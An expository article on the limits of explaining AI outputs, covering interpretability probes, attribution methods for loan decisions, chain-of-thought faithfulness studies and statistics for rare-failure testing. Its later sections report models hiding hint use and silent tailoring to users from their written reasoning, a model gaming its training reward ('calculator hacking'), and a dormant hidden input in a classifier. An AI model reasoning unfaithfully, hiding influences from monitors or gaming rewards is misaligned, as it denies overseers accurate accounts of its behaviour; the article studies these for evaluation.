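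In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. As the model copied the sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic" in early layers, "nine" in later ones and "seven" later still, although the model wrote none of these words. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". The directions that the lens shows as words can therefore affect the model's answer.

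The lens covers only a small part of the computation:

- The directions it reads account for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's numbers.
- Typically, about 25 of these directions are active at once.
- In the first third of the layers, the words are mostly meaningless.
- The basic version can find only concepts that the vocabulary expresses as a single token.

The lens may capture more of what matters than the 10% figure implies. For a typical concept, only 6–7% of the model's representation lay in the directions that the lens reads. When the researchers swapped only this part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

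However, that experiment measured what the model would report, which is what the lens is designed to find. Gurnee and colleagues also removed the lens's strongest directions from the computation. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy fell to nearly zero on questions that need two steps of reasoning, but the model did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. A language model's decision to classify a message as spam may therefore depend mostly on parts of the computation that the lens can't read.

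The lens can also omit the word for a concept the model is using. In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective, and the model correctly supplied "unacceptable". The word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked which part of speech came next.

### A limit on complete explanations

These methods may improve, but Suzuki and Wang prove in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) that when a model performs a complex task well, no explanation of the model can be both short and completely faithful.

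Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a program that receives only the explanation and the input can compute the probability of every possible output to any number of decimal places. A model's own code and parameters meet this standard, but they are too long to read. With 8 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters has 56 billion bits. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading day and night gets through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the parameters would take about 14 years.

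The theorem is an inequality:

E[−log Q(Y | X)] + E[L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y | X)] + c

Here X is an input, Y is the right output, and E is an average over inputs and outputs that occur in practice. With base-2 logarithms, every term is in bits.

- −log Q(Y | X) is the log-perplexity, which measures how unlikely the model thought the right output was. It is 1 bit if the model gave that output a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits if it gave it 1/1,024. Better models have lower values.
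- |e| is the length of the explanation in characters, and L is the largest number of bits that a character can take, which is 7 for basic English text. The logarithm after it adds little, for example 26 bits for an explanation of 8,000 bits.
- C(Y | X) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the output when given the input. A text that repeats "01" a million times has a low complexity, because a one-line loop can print it. For most sequences of a million coin tosses, no program is much shorter than the sequence itself.
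- c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output.

The proof turns an explanation into a program that prints a given output. Since the explanation determines the probability of every output, a program can arrange all outputs along a line from 0 to 1 and give each a segment as long as its probability. If an output has a probability of 1/1,024, about 10 bits, plus a few extra, are enough to locate its segment. The explanation, these bits and a fixed decoding program together print the output, so their total length can't be less than the length of the shortest program that prints it.

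For example, suppose the shortest program for a typical answer is 10,000 bits long and the model's average log-perplexity is 2,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, a completely faithful explanation must be at least 7,974 bits long, or about 1,140 characters.

Giving up any one of the four conditions removes the conflict:

- If the task is only to repeat the input, a perfect model has a complete explanation one line long.
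- If performance doesn't matter, a model can give every text of a certain length the same probability. One line explains it, but it is useless.
- If length doesn't matter, the developer can publish the code and parameters.
- If the explanation may be incomplete, it can leave things out. Suzuki and Wang recommend this for most applications.

### How much does the theorem rule out?

A program can always print an answer by containing it word for word, so the shortest program is never much longer than the answer. For a yes-or-no decision, such as refusing a loan, the complexity is at most a small constant, so the theorem sets no useful minimum length for an explanation. For a one-page answer, the theorem can't require an explanation much longer than a page, which most people could read.

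The theorem requires a longer explanation when we treat many questions as a single input. Suppose a model has learned the birthdays of 10,000 people. One birthday takes at most about 8.5 bits, but if the dates follow no pattern, all 10,000 take about 85,000 bits. An explanation that lets a program compute every answer must contain this information, so it needs at least 12,000 characters. For ten million such facts, it needs 12 million characters. The theorem is therefore a much stronger objection to a complete explanation of a whole language model than to a complete explanation of one short answer.

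Another weakness is that part of the complexity may be randomness. The shortest program for a sequence of 1,000 coin tosses is usually about 1,000 bits long. But the best possible model gives each sequence a probability of 1 in 2^1000, so its log-perplexity is also 1,000 bits. The two cancel out, and the theorem allows a very short explanation, such as "each toss has a 50% chance of heads." Only complexity beyond this unavoidable randomness, or entropy, requires a long explanation. Much of what makes loans hard to predict may be randomness of this kind, which would fit the evidence that readable models lose little accuracy on tabular data.

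Suzuki and Wang accept that the inequality would place no limit on explanations if the complexity were no larger than the entropy. They give an example in which the complexity can exceed the entropy by any amount. In it, a single question always has the same right answer, a long text without any pattern. The entropy is zero because the answer never changes, but every program that prints the text has to contain nearly all of it. The example proves that the gap can be large, but it was built for that purpose and doesn't show how large the gap is for translation or conversation. The birthdays are a more realistic case, since they are fixed but arbitrary.

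Nobody can measure the gap for a real task, because no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general. The complexity of language would be low if a short program could write good text. Suzuki and Wang expect it to be high because programs wrote poor text until large language models arrived. They present this as a hypothesis that calculation can't confirm. It is plausible, but there may be a much shorter program that nobody has found.

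The theorem also doesn't limit how good an incomplete explanation can be, and Suzuki and Wang leave this question for future work. A slightly less faithful explanation might be much shorter. For example, the sentence "The model has learned the birthday of everyone in this encyclopedia and picks a random date for anyone else" leaves out every date, but a user who reads it can work out which of the model's answers to check.

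## What does an explanation of one output show?

When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant usually wants a reason that fits in a sentence or two. Software can produce one for a model of any size. A post hoc explanation is an account of an output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterward. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computed. An explanation that short leaves out most of a large model, and Suzuki and Wang's theorem shows that this is unavoidable for sufficiently complex tasks. Such an explanation can still be useful if the reader knows which conclusions it supports.

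### Three ways to explain a refusal

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the model near one input with a simpler model:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's record.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give a copy more weight the closer it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs and report its weights.

Suppose a model's score stays at 0.2 up to a debt ratio of 0.6, then rises by 0.1 for every additional 0.1 in the ratio. For an applicant with a ratio of 0.7, LIME finds the correct local slope, a rise of 0.1 per 0.1, if its copies of the applicant have ratios between 0.6 and 0.8. If the copies are equally weighted and spread evenly between 0.2 and 1.2, LIME finds a rise of only 0.065 per 0.1, because its line also has to fit the flat part. The explanation therefore depends on what the user counts as nearby.

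A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision. A program tries changed inputs, keeps those that reverse the decision, and reports the one closest to the original. The logistic loan classifier would have approved the applicant it refused if the applicant had no missed payment or a debt ratio below about 0.67. To decide which change is smaller, someone has to choose how much debt counts as equal to one missed payment. The applicant can pay off debt but can't undo a missed payment, so only lowering the debt ratio is useful as advice.

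SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the difference between the applicant's score and a comparison score among the features. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The method starts from the comparison case and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the score. It then averages each feature's changes over every possible order. Twenty features have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, so programs sample the orders or use shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

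### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose two loan models use only two yes-or-no risk factors and give these default scores:

| Risk factors | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Missed payment only | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| High debt only | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An applicant has both factors, and the comparison case has neither. Under model A, adding the missed payment first raises the score by 0.2, and the debt then raises it by 0.5. In the other order, the debt adds 0.1 and the missed payment adds 0.6. The Shapley values are the averages:

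missed payment: (0.2 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.4

high debt: (0.5 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.3

Under model B, the missed payment adds 0.4 and the debt adds 0.3 in either order, so the Shapley values are the same as the other model's. The applicant would receive the same explanation from both models.

The models treat other people differently, though. With a threshold of 0.5, someone with only a missed payment gets the loan under model A (0.4) but not under model B (0.6). In model A, the two factors interact, adding 0.2 and 0.1 separately but 0.7 together. The Shapley method splits the extra 0.4 equally between them, and the reader can't tell that it did so.

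Any model gets this explanation if it scores 0.2 for neither factor, 0.9 for both, and 0.1 more for a missed payment alone than for high debt alone. For example, it could score 0.1 for a missed payment alone and 0 for high debt alone. A missed payment by itself would then lower the risk score from 0.2 to 0.1, although its Shapley value for this applicant is +0.4.

Counterfactuals do distinguish these two models. Under model A, removing either factor would get the applicant the loan. Under model B, removing the debt leaves the score at 0.6, which is still too high. Removing the missed payment lowers it to 0.5, which is enough if the bank refuses only scores above the threshold.

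Shapley values also depend on the comparison. If the bank compares the same applicant with someone who has high debt but no missed payment, the debt's share is zero, because both have high debt. The missed payment's share becomes 0.6 under model A and stays at 0.4 under model B.

### Attributions and the effect of a change

An applicant who reads that income lowered their risk score by 0.2 will probably assume that a higher income would lower it further. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this doesn't follow. Their main theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

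- Completeness: the features' shares add up to the difference between this output and the average output for a comparison group.
- Linearity: if a model only adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the share it would get on its own.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, another widely used attribution method.

The problem is easiest to see when income is the model's only input. Completeness then requires income's share to be the applicant's score minus the average score. For a score of 0.5 and an average of 0.7, the share is −0.2, whether the score rises or falls with income near this applicant. A programmer could change the share to +0.2 without changing the model near the applicant, by lowering the scores of people with very different incomes until the average is 0.3. The share depends partly on those people's scores, but the effect of a small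 pay rise depends only on how the model scores incomes close to the applicant's.

The theorem works the same way with more features. For any two behaviours near the applicant, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls, there are two models, one with each behaviour, for which the attribution gives income the same share. If a rule for telling the behaviours apart using the attribution recognises every rising model at least 80% of the time, it recognises some falling models no more than about 20% of the time. Ignoring the attribution and guessing "rising" 80% of the time would do equally well.

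The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously, that the comparison group includes cases outside the neighbourhood, and that the type of model is flexible enough for its outputs to follow a different pattern there. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition. The theorem is an impossibility result about the worst case, and it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models.

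Bilodeau and colleagues also tested explanation methods on networks trained on eight standard datasets. They checked whether each method could tell if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. LIME and the gradient (the slope of the output at the exact input) could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

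They recommend running the model repeatedly with changed inputs. They found the right answers in their experiments this way, using 20 copies of an example that differed in only one feature. A bank with access to its own model can do the same for each refused applicant, and four runs are enough to learn everything about model A. The number of runs grows quickly if the bank tests combinations of many features.

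This limits what people can conclude from published attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain entry requirements had no effect on the survival results. That conclusion may be correct, but the Shapley values alone can't establish it.

An explanation can also keep more information by attributing effects to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but gives a positive result for grouped attributions. For the loan models, a grouped account would give the missed payment 0.2, the debt 0.1 and the pair 0.4 under model A. Under model B, it would give them 0.4, 0.3 and 0. The two explanations would no longer be identical, but with many features the list of groups could become as hard to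 read as the model.

### Conflicting explanations

Explanation methods often disagree about the same output. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the practitioners interviewed had run into this in their daily work. In 86% of the responses to an online survey, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict.

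Some of these conflicts arise because the methods answer different questions. Under model A, the effect of the missed payment is 0.6 if the user asks what would happen without it, 0.2 if they ask what it would do to someone with no other risk factor, and 0.4 if they ask for its average share. All three numbers are correct, so preferring one method is reasonable only if it answers the user's question.

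Explanations can also differ because the models differ. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulated 10,000 credit scores with a known formula:

score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilization

Here history is the length of the credit history, inquiries are checks by lenders, delinquencies are late payments, and utilization is the share of available credit in use. Li trained five kinds of model, described as equally accurate, and computed SHAP values for each:

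| Feature | True formula | Random forest | Support vector machine | Multilayer network | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 41.8 |
| History | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 35.4 | 31.4 |
| Utilization | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 |
| Delinquencies | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

The values for the true formula match the average size of each feature's effect over all customers. For example, inquiries are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so their average distance from the mean is 2.5, and 2.5 × 15 = 37.5.

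The models disagree less than the paper's title suggests. All five rank inquiries first and history second. Only delinquencies and utilization swap places in two models, and their true values are almost equal. The table also doesn't show that SHAP described any model incorrectly. Each model learned a slightly different approximation of the formula, so correct explanations should differ slightly too.

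Li also proves a theorem about explanations that are simpler than the true relationship. Suppose the explanation predicts almost as well as the truth overall, to within ε, but has an average excess loss of at least δ in some region. If a share λ of the cases moves into that region, the explanation's excess loss is at least:

λδ − ε

With δ = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, this is 0.04. The theorem is a warning about distribution shift, and it matters only if the new cases fall in the region where the explanation is wrong. Li writes that the shift leaves the true model unaffected, but the proof shows only that the model's loss changes by at most λ times the largest possible loss. If losses range from 0 to 1, that limit is 0.1 here.

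Li proposes to remedy this with a set of explanations instead of a single one. An explanation belongs to the set if it is close to the true relationship and if a model given it as an additional input predicts nearly as well as possible. One language model writes an explanation of the data, a second uses it to make predictions, and a third revises the instructions after errors. Several such groups of three models run in parallel from differently worded instructions, and the final explanation combines their results.

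In a test on the simulated credit scores, a language model's typical error (the root mean square error) was 5.97 without an explanation, 3.36 with an explanation that contained 10% noise, and 0.81 with the true explanation. This is good evidence that explanations can help prediction. But Li calls an explanation faithful if it is close to the true relationship in the data, whereas a refused applicant needs to know what the bank's model did, even if the model was wrong.

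The proposal also assumes that a badly wrong explanation can't lead to near-optimal predictions by accident. This may not hold, because in the earlier example of two credit agencies with nearly identical reports, very different weights gave nearly the same predictions.

Correlated features like these cause much larger disagreements than the independent features in Li's table. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider a credit model that uses both income and the debt-to-income ratio. Across 20 retrainings with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income as the most important feature about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions of this kind in 68% of them.

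The proof starts with two good models, one that relies more on income and one that relies more on the debt ratio. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when the bank switches models, so it isn't stable. The only way to avoid this is to call the two features equal, but then the ranking isn't complete.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 models, which they report reduces reversals to below 1%. The average is useful for learning which features matter for a task, but it describes all 25 models together, and the applicant's refusal came from only one of them.

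### Can good test results replace an explanation?

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) argue in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that judging a model only by its predictions isn't enough, even if explanations are this unreliable. They prove that two models can have identical accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage in testing and still behave very differently in use.

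Their construction can be applied to the logistic loan classifier by adding a third input, a flag that is 0 for every applicant in the test data. One version of the model ignores the flag and another gives it a weight of −5, so both produce the same test results. Later, someone applies with a debt ratio of 0.8, one missed payment and a flag of 1. The first version still gives a score of 0.55 and refuses the loan. In the second, the weighted sum falls from 0.2 to −4.8 and the score to 0.008, so the applicant gets the loan. In a simulation by Shakhovska and colleagues, activating such an input made the two models' accuracy diverge, to 82% and 41%.

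The proof depends on defining a prediction certificate narrowly, as anything one can compute from the inputs, true answers and outputs in the test data. An explanation certificate instead uses the model's sensitivity to each input, which would reveal the weight of −5. Shakhovska and colleagues say they prove only that such pairs of models exist, not that deployed models usually contain a dormant input. A second theorem covers inputs that vary slightly in testing, in which case the two models' test results also differ slightly.

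They conclude that nobody can certify a model against this failure in advance without access to its internals. That holds under their definition, which excludes tests on applicants who aren't in the test data. But a tester without such access could invent an applicant with a flag of 1 and run the model. This test would be easy with one flag, and much harder if the model reacted only to a particular combination of 30 flags, because there are about a billion possible combinations.

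Sensitivities can also miss a hidden input. If the model adds −5 times the product of two flags, and both are 0 in testing, a small change to either one alone has no effect. The SHAP explanations that customers receive reveal even less. They would give even the single flag a share of zero for every test applicant, because the flag never differs from the comparison group. The theorem is therefore a good argument for inspecting a model as well as testing it, but it doesn't show that SHAP or LIME can be used for that inspection.

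### A language model's account of its own reasoning

A language model can also produce its own explanation. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can be part of the computation, as when DeepSeek-R1 spelled out "DEEPSEEK" to count the Ds, but they may leave out things that affected the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where a model's written steps differ from its computation. In one, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal features showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with features that act like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When researchers asked how it had got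 the answer, it described the school method of carrying digits.

Researchers can rarely trace the internal computation in such detail, so most experiments use hints:

1. Ask a question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

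If 30 of 100 answers switch and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 21 of them, the acknowledgment rate is 21/30 = 70%. But an answer might also switch by chance, with no influence from the hint to acknowledge. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is less likely to give the hinted answer by chance.

An earlier study of this kind found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models with publicly available parameters on 498 multiple-choice questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the type of hint mattered a great deal:

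| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These percentages also depend on how the reasoning is judged. The overall rate was 69.7% when the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged it, and 82.6% when keyword rules and a panel of three other models did. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with the Claude judge, almost twice its earlier 39%, but Young used more explicit hints and possibly a newer version of the model. The increase is therefore weak evidence that models have become more faithful.

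Users who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers.

The most recent large test uses information about the user's opinions instead of hints about the right answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for help with questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The user's leanings appeared either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned, such as emails. They were either summarised explicitly or left for the model to infer. Among answers that agreed with the user's leanings, the researchers counted how often the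 model wrote in its reasoning that it had decided to tailor the answer.

For all 15 models, this decision appeared in the reasoning 8 to 77 percentage points less often when the information came from a tool. It also appeared less often when the model had to infer the user's views. Some answers would have agreed with the user anyway, so not every omission is a false account. Gema and colleagues limited this problem by counting only cases where the model took no firm position without the information.

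The measure of how often a monitor would miss this behaviour is the share of all answers that follow the user's views without stating the decision. If half of all answers follow the user's views and 60% of those state the decision, the silent share is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. This share was higher for tools on every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

Telling the models to name their sources and explain how each one shaped the answer narrowed the difference for seven models and widened it for four. In four of those seven, it narrowed mainly because the models more often silently tailored their answers to information in the user's message. The exact rates depended on the judge, as in Young's study. A second judge gave every model a higher rate of stated decisions, but Gema and colleagues found the same overall pattern.

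Barez and colleagues recommend keeping written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but not treating it as a sufficient explanation without further checks. They also cite other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. An account that omits the hint may still describe the other steps correctly, and Barez and colleagues don't require an explanation to mention every internal computation.

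For a monitor, an acknowledged hint is much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose a hint determines 100 of 1,000 answers, and the reasoning acknowledges it in 70 of those and never in the other 900. The hint then determined all 70 flagged answers, but also 30 of the 930 unflagged ones. Reading the reasoning is worthwhile because it lowers the risk for an unflagged answer from 10% to about 3%, but it doesn't rule out that the hint determined that answer.

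### What partial explanations are still good for

An incomplete explanation can still expose a faulty cue. Suppose LIME suggests that the seed-sorting network relies on the white tray. A developer can test this by editing one photograph so that the same seed lies on a grey tray, then running the network again. If the answer changes from "weed" to "good seed", the background affects the decision and the network has a fault. If the answer stays the same, the developer has learned less, because the tray may still matter in other photographs.

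An appeal can succeed on similarly limited information. If the bank gives the missed payment as a reason and the applicant can prove that they paid on time, the bank can correct the record and run the model again. The applicant would then get the loan under both model A and model B, even though the Shapley values can't distinguish the two. Such an appeal needs an explanation that lists the inputs the model used, whether or not the applicant has a legal right to one.

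Before advising the applicant to pay off the debt, the bank should run the model with the debt removed. The debt's Shapley value of 0.3 doesn't show whether paying it off would be enough, since that would get the applicant the loan under model A but not under model B. Advice based on this check holds only while the bank keeps the same model and threshold. Under model B, an applicant without the missed payment is exactly at the threshold, so a slight change after retraining could lead to another refusal.

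Explanations can also guide repairs, as long as developers measure the results separately. For the seed sorter, they could add photographs of both kinds of seed on trays of every colour, retrain the network, and test it on new photographs from the grey belt. If it makes fewer errors there, the repair has worked, even if the explanation that prompted it was only partly right.

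## How do developers work without knowing individual outcomes?

A developer who can't tell whether the next output will be wrong can still put an upper limit on how often outputs are wrong. The developer can also have the model pass doubtful cases to a person, and can monitor the system once people use it. None of these methods requires explaining any single output.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a bank tests a program that summarises loan files. It runs the program on 300 files and finds no serious errors. As with Valiant's bound for training samples, this could be luck. If every file has the same probability p of a serious error, and the errors are independent, the chance that n files all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The bank can rule out any error rate that would make a clean test very unlikely, say less than 5%:

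(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 clean files, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact number of clean files needed for 1% as 299. The 95% describes the method, not this particular program. If the true error rate were above 1%, a test of 300 files would come out clean less than 5% of the time.

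If a model has no failures in n trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, so a developer needs about 3 million trials without a failure to claim a rate of at most one in a million. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and the same claim then requires 4.7 million trials. Even a rate of one in a million may be too high for a large service, since it means 1,000 failures in every billion requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

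Driverless cars have the same problem. To show that its cars cause at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need them to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, nearly 14 years. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) therefore recommends combining road tests with evidence from the system's design and verification, because relying on tests alone would be infeasible for the most demanding targets.

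### Getting more out of each test

Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, measures how far a clean result, meaning no harmful answers, should change a developer's beliefs about a model. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either 1% or 0.5% of the time. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a well-known safety benchmark, multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.3.

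Developers can learn more by using better prompts as well as more of them. If a team of testers can get a harmful answer out of 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt by the team multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer to shift the odds as much between a dangerous model with a harmful-answer rate of 0.1% and an acceptable one with a rate of 0.05%. Kaur made up the testers' success rates as an illustration, and in practice nobody knows them precisely.

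Jones and colleagues get more information from each prompt. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small probability of answering it, and researchers can often calculate that probability without waiting for a harmful answer. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably as the number of prompts increases, so researchers can extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method extrapolates from only the ten riskiest prompts, so a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast.

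### When the rule of three is misleading

The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use. OpenAI has tried to achieve this by using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an older model, cut them off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations.

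The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, such as the tools available to the model. On average, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Where the rates changed substantially, the forecasts were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of 11 categories.

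The rule also assumes that failures are independent. The research organisation METR tests AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task therefore adds less information than trying a new one. If a developer runs 300 tasks ten times each without a failure, the rule seems to give a limit of 3/3,000, or 0.1%. But if the agent either always or never fails on a given task, the developer has only 300 independent trials, and the limit is 1%.

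Updates cause a different problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that tests support a reliability claim only for the software version that the developer tested. If the driverless car company changes its software every month, it can never complete 300 million miles with one version.

Finally, the developer has to fix the number of trials in advance. Suppose a program fails 1% of the time, and the developer restarts the count after each failure until 300 trials in a row are clean. The developer will eventually get such a run, after about 1,940 trials on average, even though the program hasn't improved.

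### Deciding when to stop testing

Developers want to look at test results as they come in. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that lets them do this while limiting the probability that the next session will reveal a kind of failure they haven't seen before.

The method works like a series of bets. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that this probability is below 10%. Each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.05, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.55. If the probability is exactly 10%, the gambler breaks even on average:

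0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1

A developer can test whether a model's failure probability is below 10% by tracking an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each session that the model will succeed. The odds are set so that the gambler breaks even on average if the failure probability is exactly 10% and loses on average if it is higher. In either case, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can check the total after every session and stop once it reaches $20. Without any new failures this takes 62 sessions, compared with 29 for a test whose size the developer fixed in advance, because checking after every session requires more evidence. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times.

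Testing real agents takes much longer because new kinds of failure keep appearing. Li and colleagues drew sessions at random from about 5,000 real coding sessions, whose failures had been sorted into 538 kinds. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to get the limit below 10%. That limit doesn't cover kinds of failure the developer has already found, which can still recur unless someone fixes them.

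### Handing over uncertain cases

Instead of lowering the model's error rate, a developer can let it abstain, which means that it passes a case to a person or another procedure. Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, an error rate of 5%. The developer has it hand over the 200 cases it is least certain about, and these contain 35 of the errors:

| | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
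| All cases | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Handed over | 200 | 35 | 17.5% |
| Decided by the model | 800 | 15 | 1.9% |

The model now looks much better, but someone still has to decide the 200 cases, which are probably difficult for people too. If the reviewers get 10% of them wrong, they make 20 errors, and the whole system makes 35 instead of 50. If they accept the model's answers, the total is 50 again.

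Abstention fails when the model is confidently wrong. If errors were as common among confident answers as among uncertain ones, the 200 uncertain cases would contain only 10 errors, and the model would still be wrong on 40 of the other 800, or 5%. Distribution shift can cause this overconfidence. For a seed with a measurement of 3, the sorter calculates a 1.8% chance of error. If the sensor has drifted and the true value is 2, the chance of error is 12%, but the sorter will still treat the seed as an easy case.

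A developer can find confident errors by also checking a random sample of the cases that the model decides. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches with a language model that judged whether coding sessions contained failures:

| Who decides whether a session failed | Sessions needed | Sessions with a verified answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verified answer every time | 3,045 | 3,045 |
| Language model, with uncertain cases handed over | 6,291 | 3,297 |
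| Language model, with some sessions audited to correct its errors | 8,943 | 896 |

Handing over the uncertain cases saved no checking here, because the method needed more sessions to allow for the judge's mistakes. Audits saved 71% of the checking but nearly tripled the number of sessions. The researchers tested only simple versions of both approaches, so better tuning might change the comparison.

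### Do human reviewers correct the model?

A reviewer can improve on the model only by sometimes disagreeing with it and being right often enough when they do. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether arbitrary differences in a model's output carry over into reviewers' decisions, using a field experiment with 19,545 applications at a selective US university during the 2022 admissions cycle.

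Researchers trained two models to predict whether a university would admit an applicant, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.869 and 0.878 on one set of past applications. Both scored every applicant from 1 to 10, but gave different scores to 73.2% of them. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the admissions officers, who didn't know which model it came from.

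Among the 14,305 applicants whom the models scored differently, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, which is compatible with no effect. The estimated effect also didn't grow consistently with the gap between the scores.

The result rules out effects larger than about one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a one-point effect would still change an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment therefore shows that the scores didn't dominate the decisions, but it can't rule out an effect that some applicants would care about.

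It also doesn't show that the officers corrected the models' mistakes. They may have paid little attention to the scores, or they may have used them while ignoring small differences between them. Lee and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. The university had presented the scores as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, not as recommendations, and the officers also read essays and reference letters. Reviewers with less information or less time might follow a score more closely.

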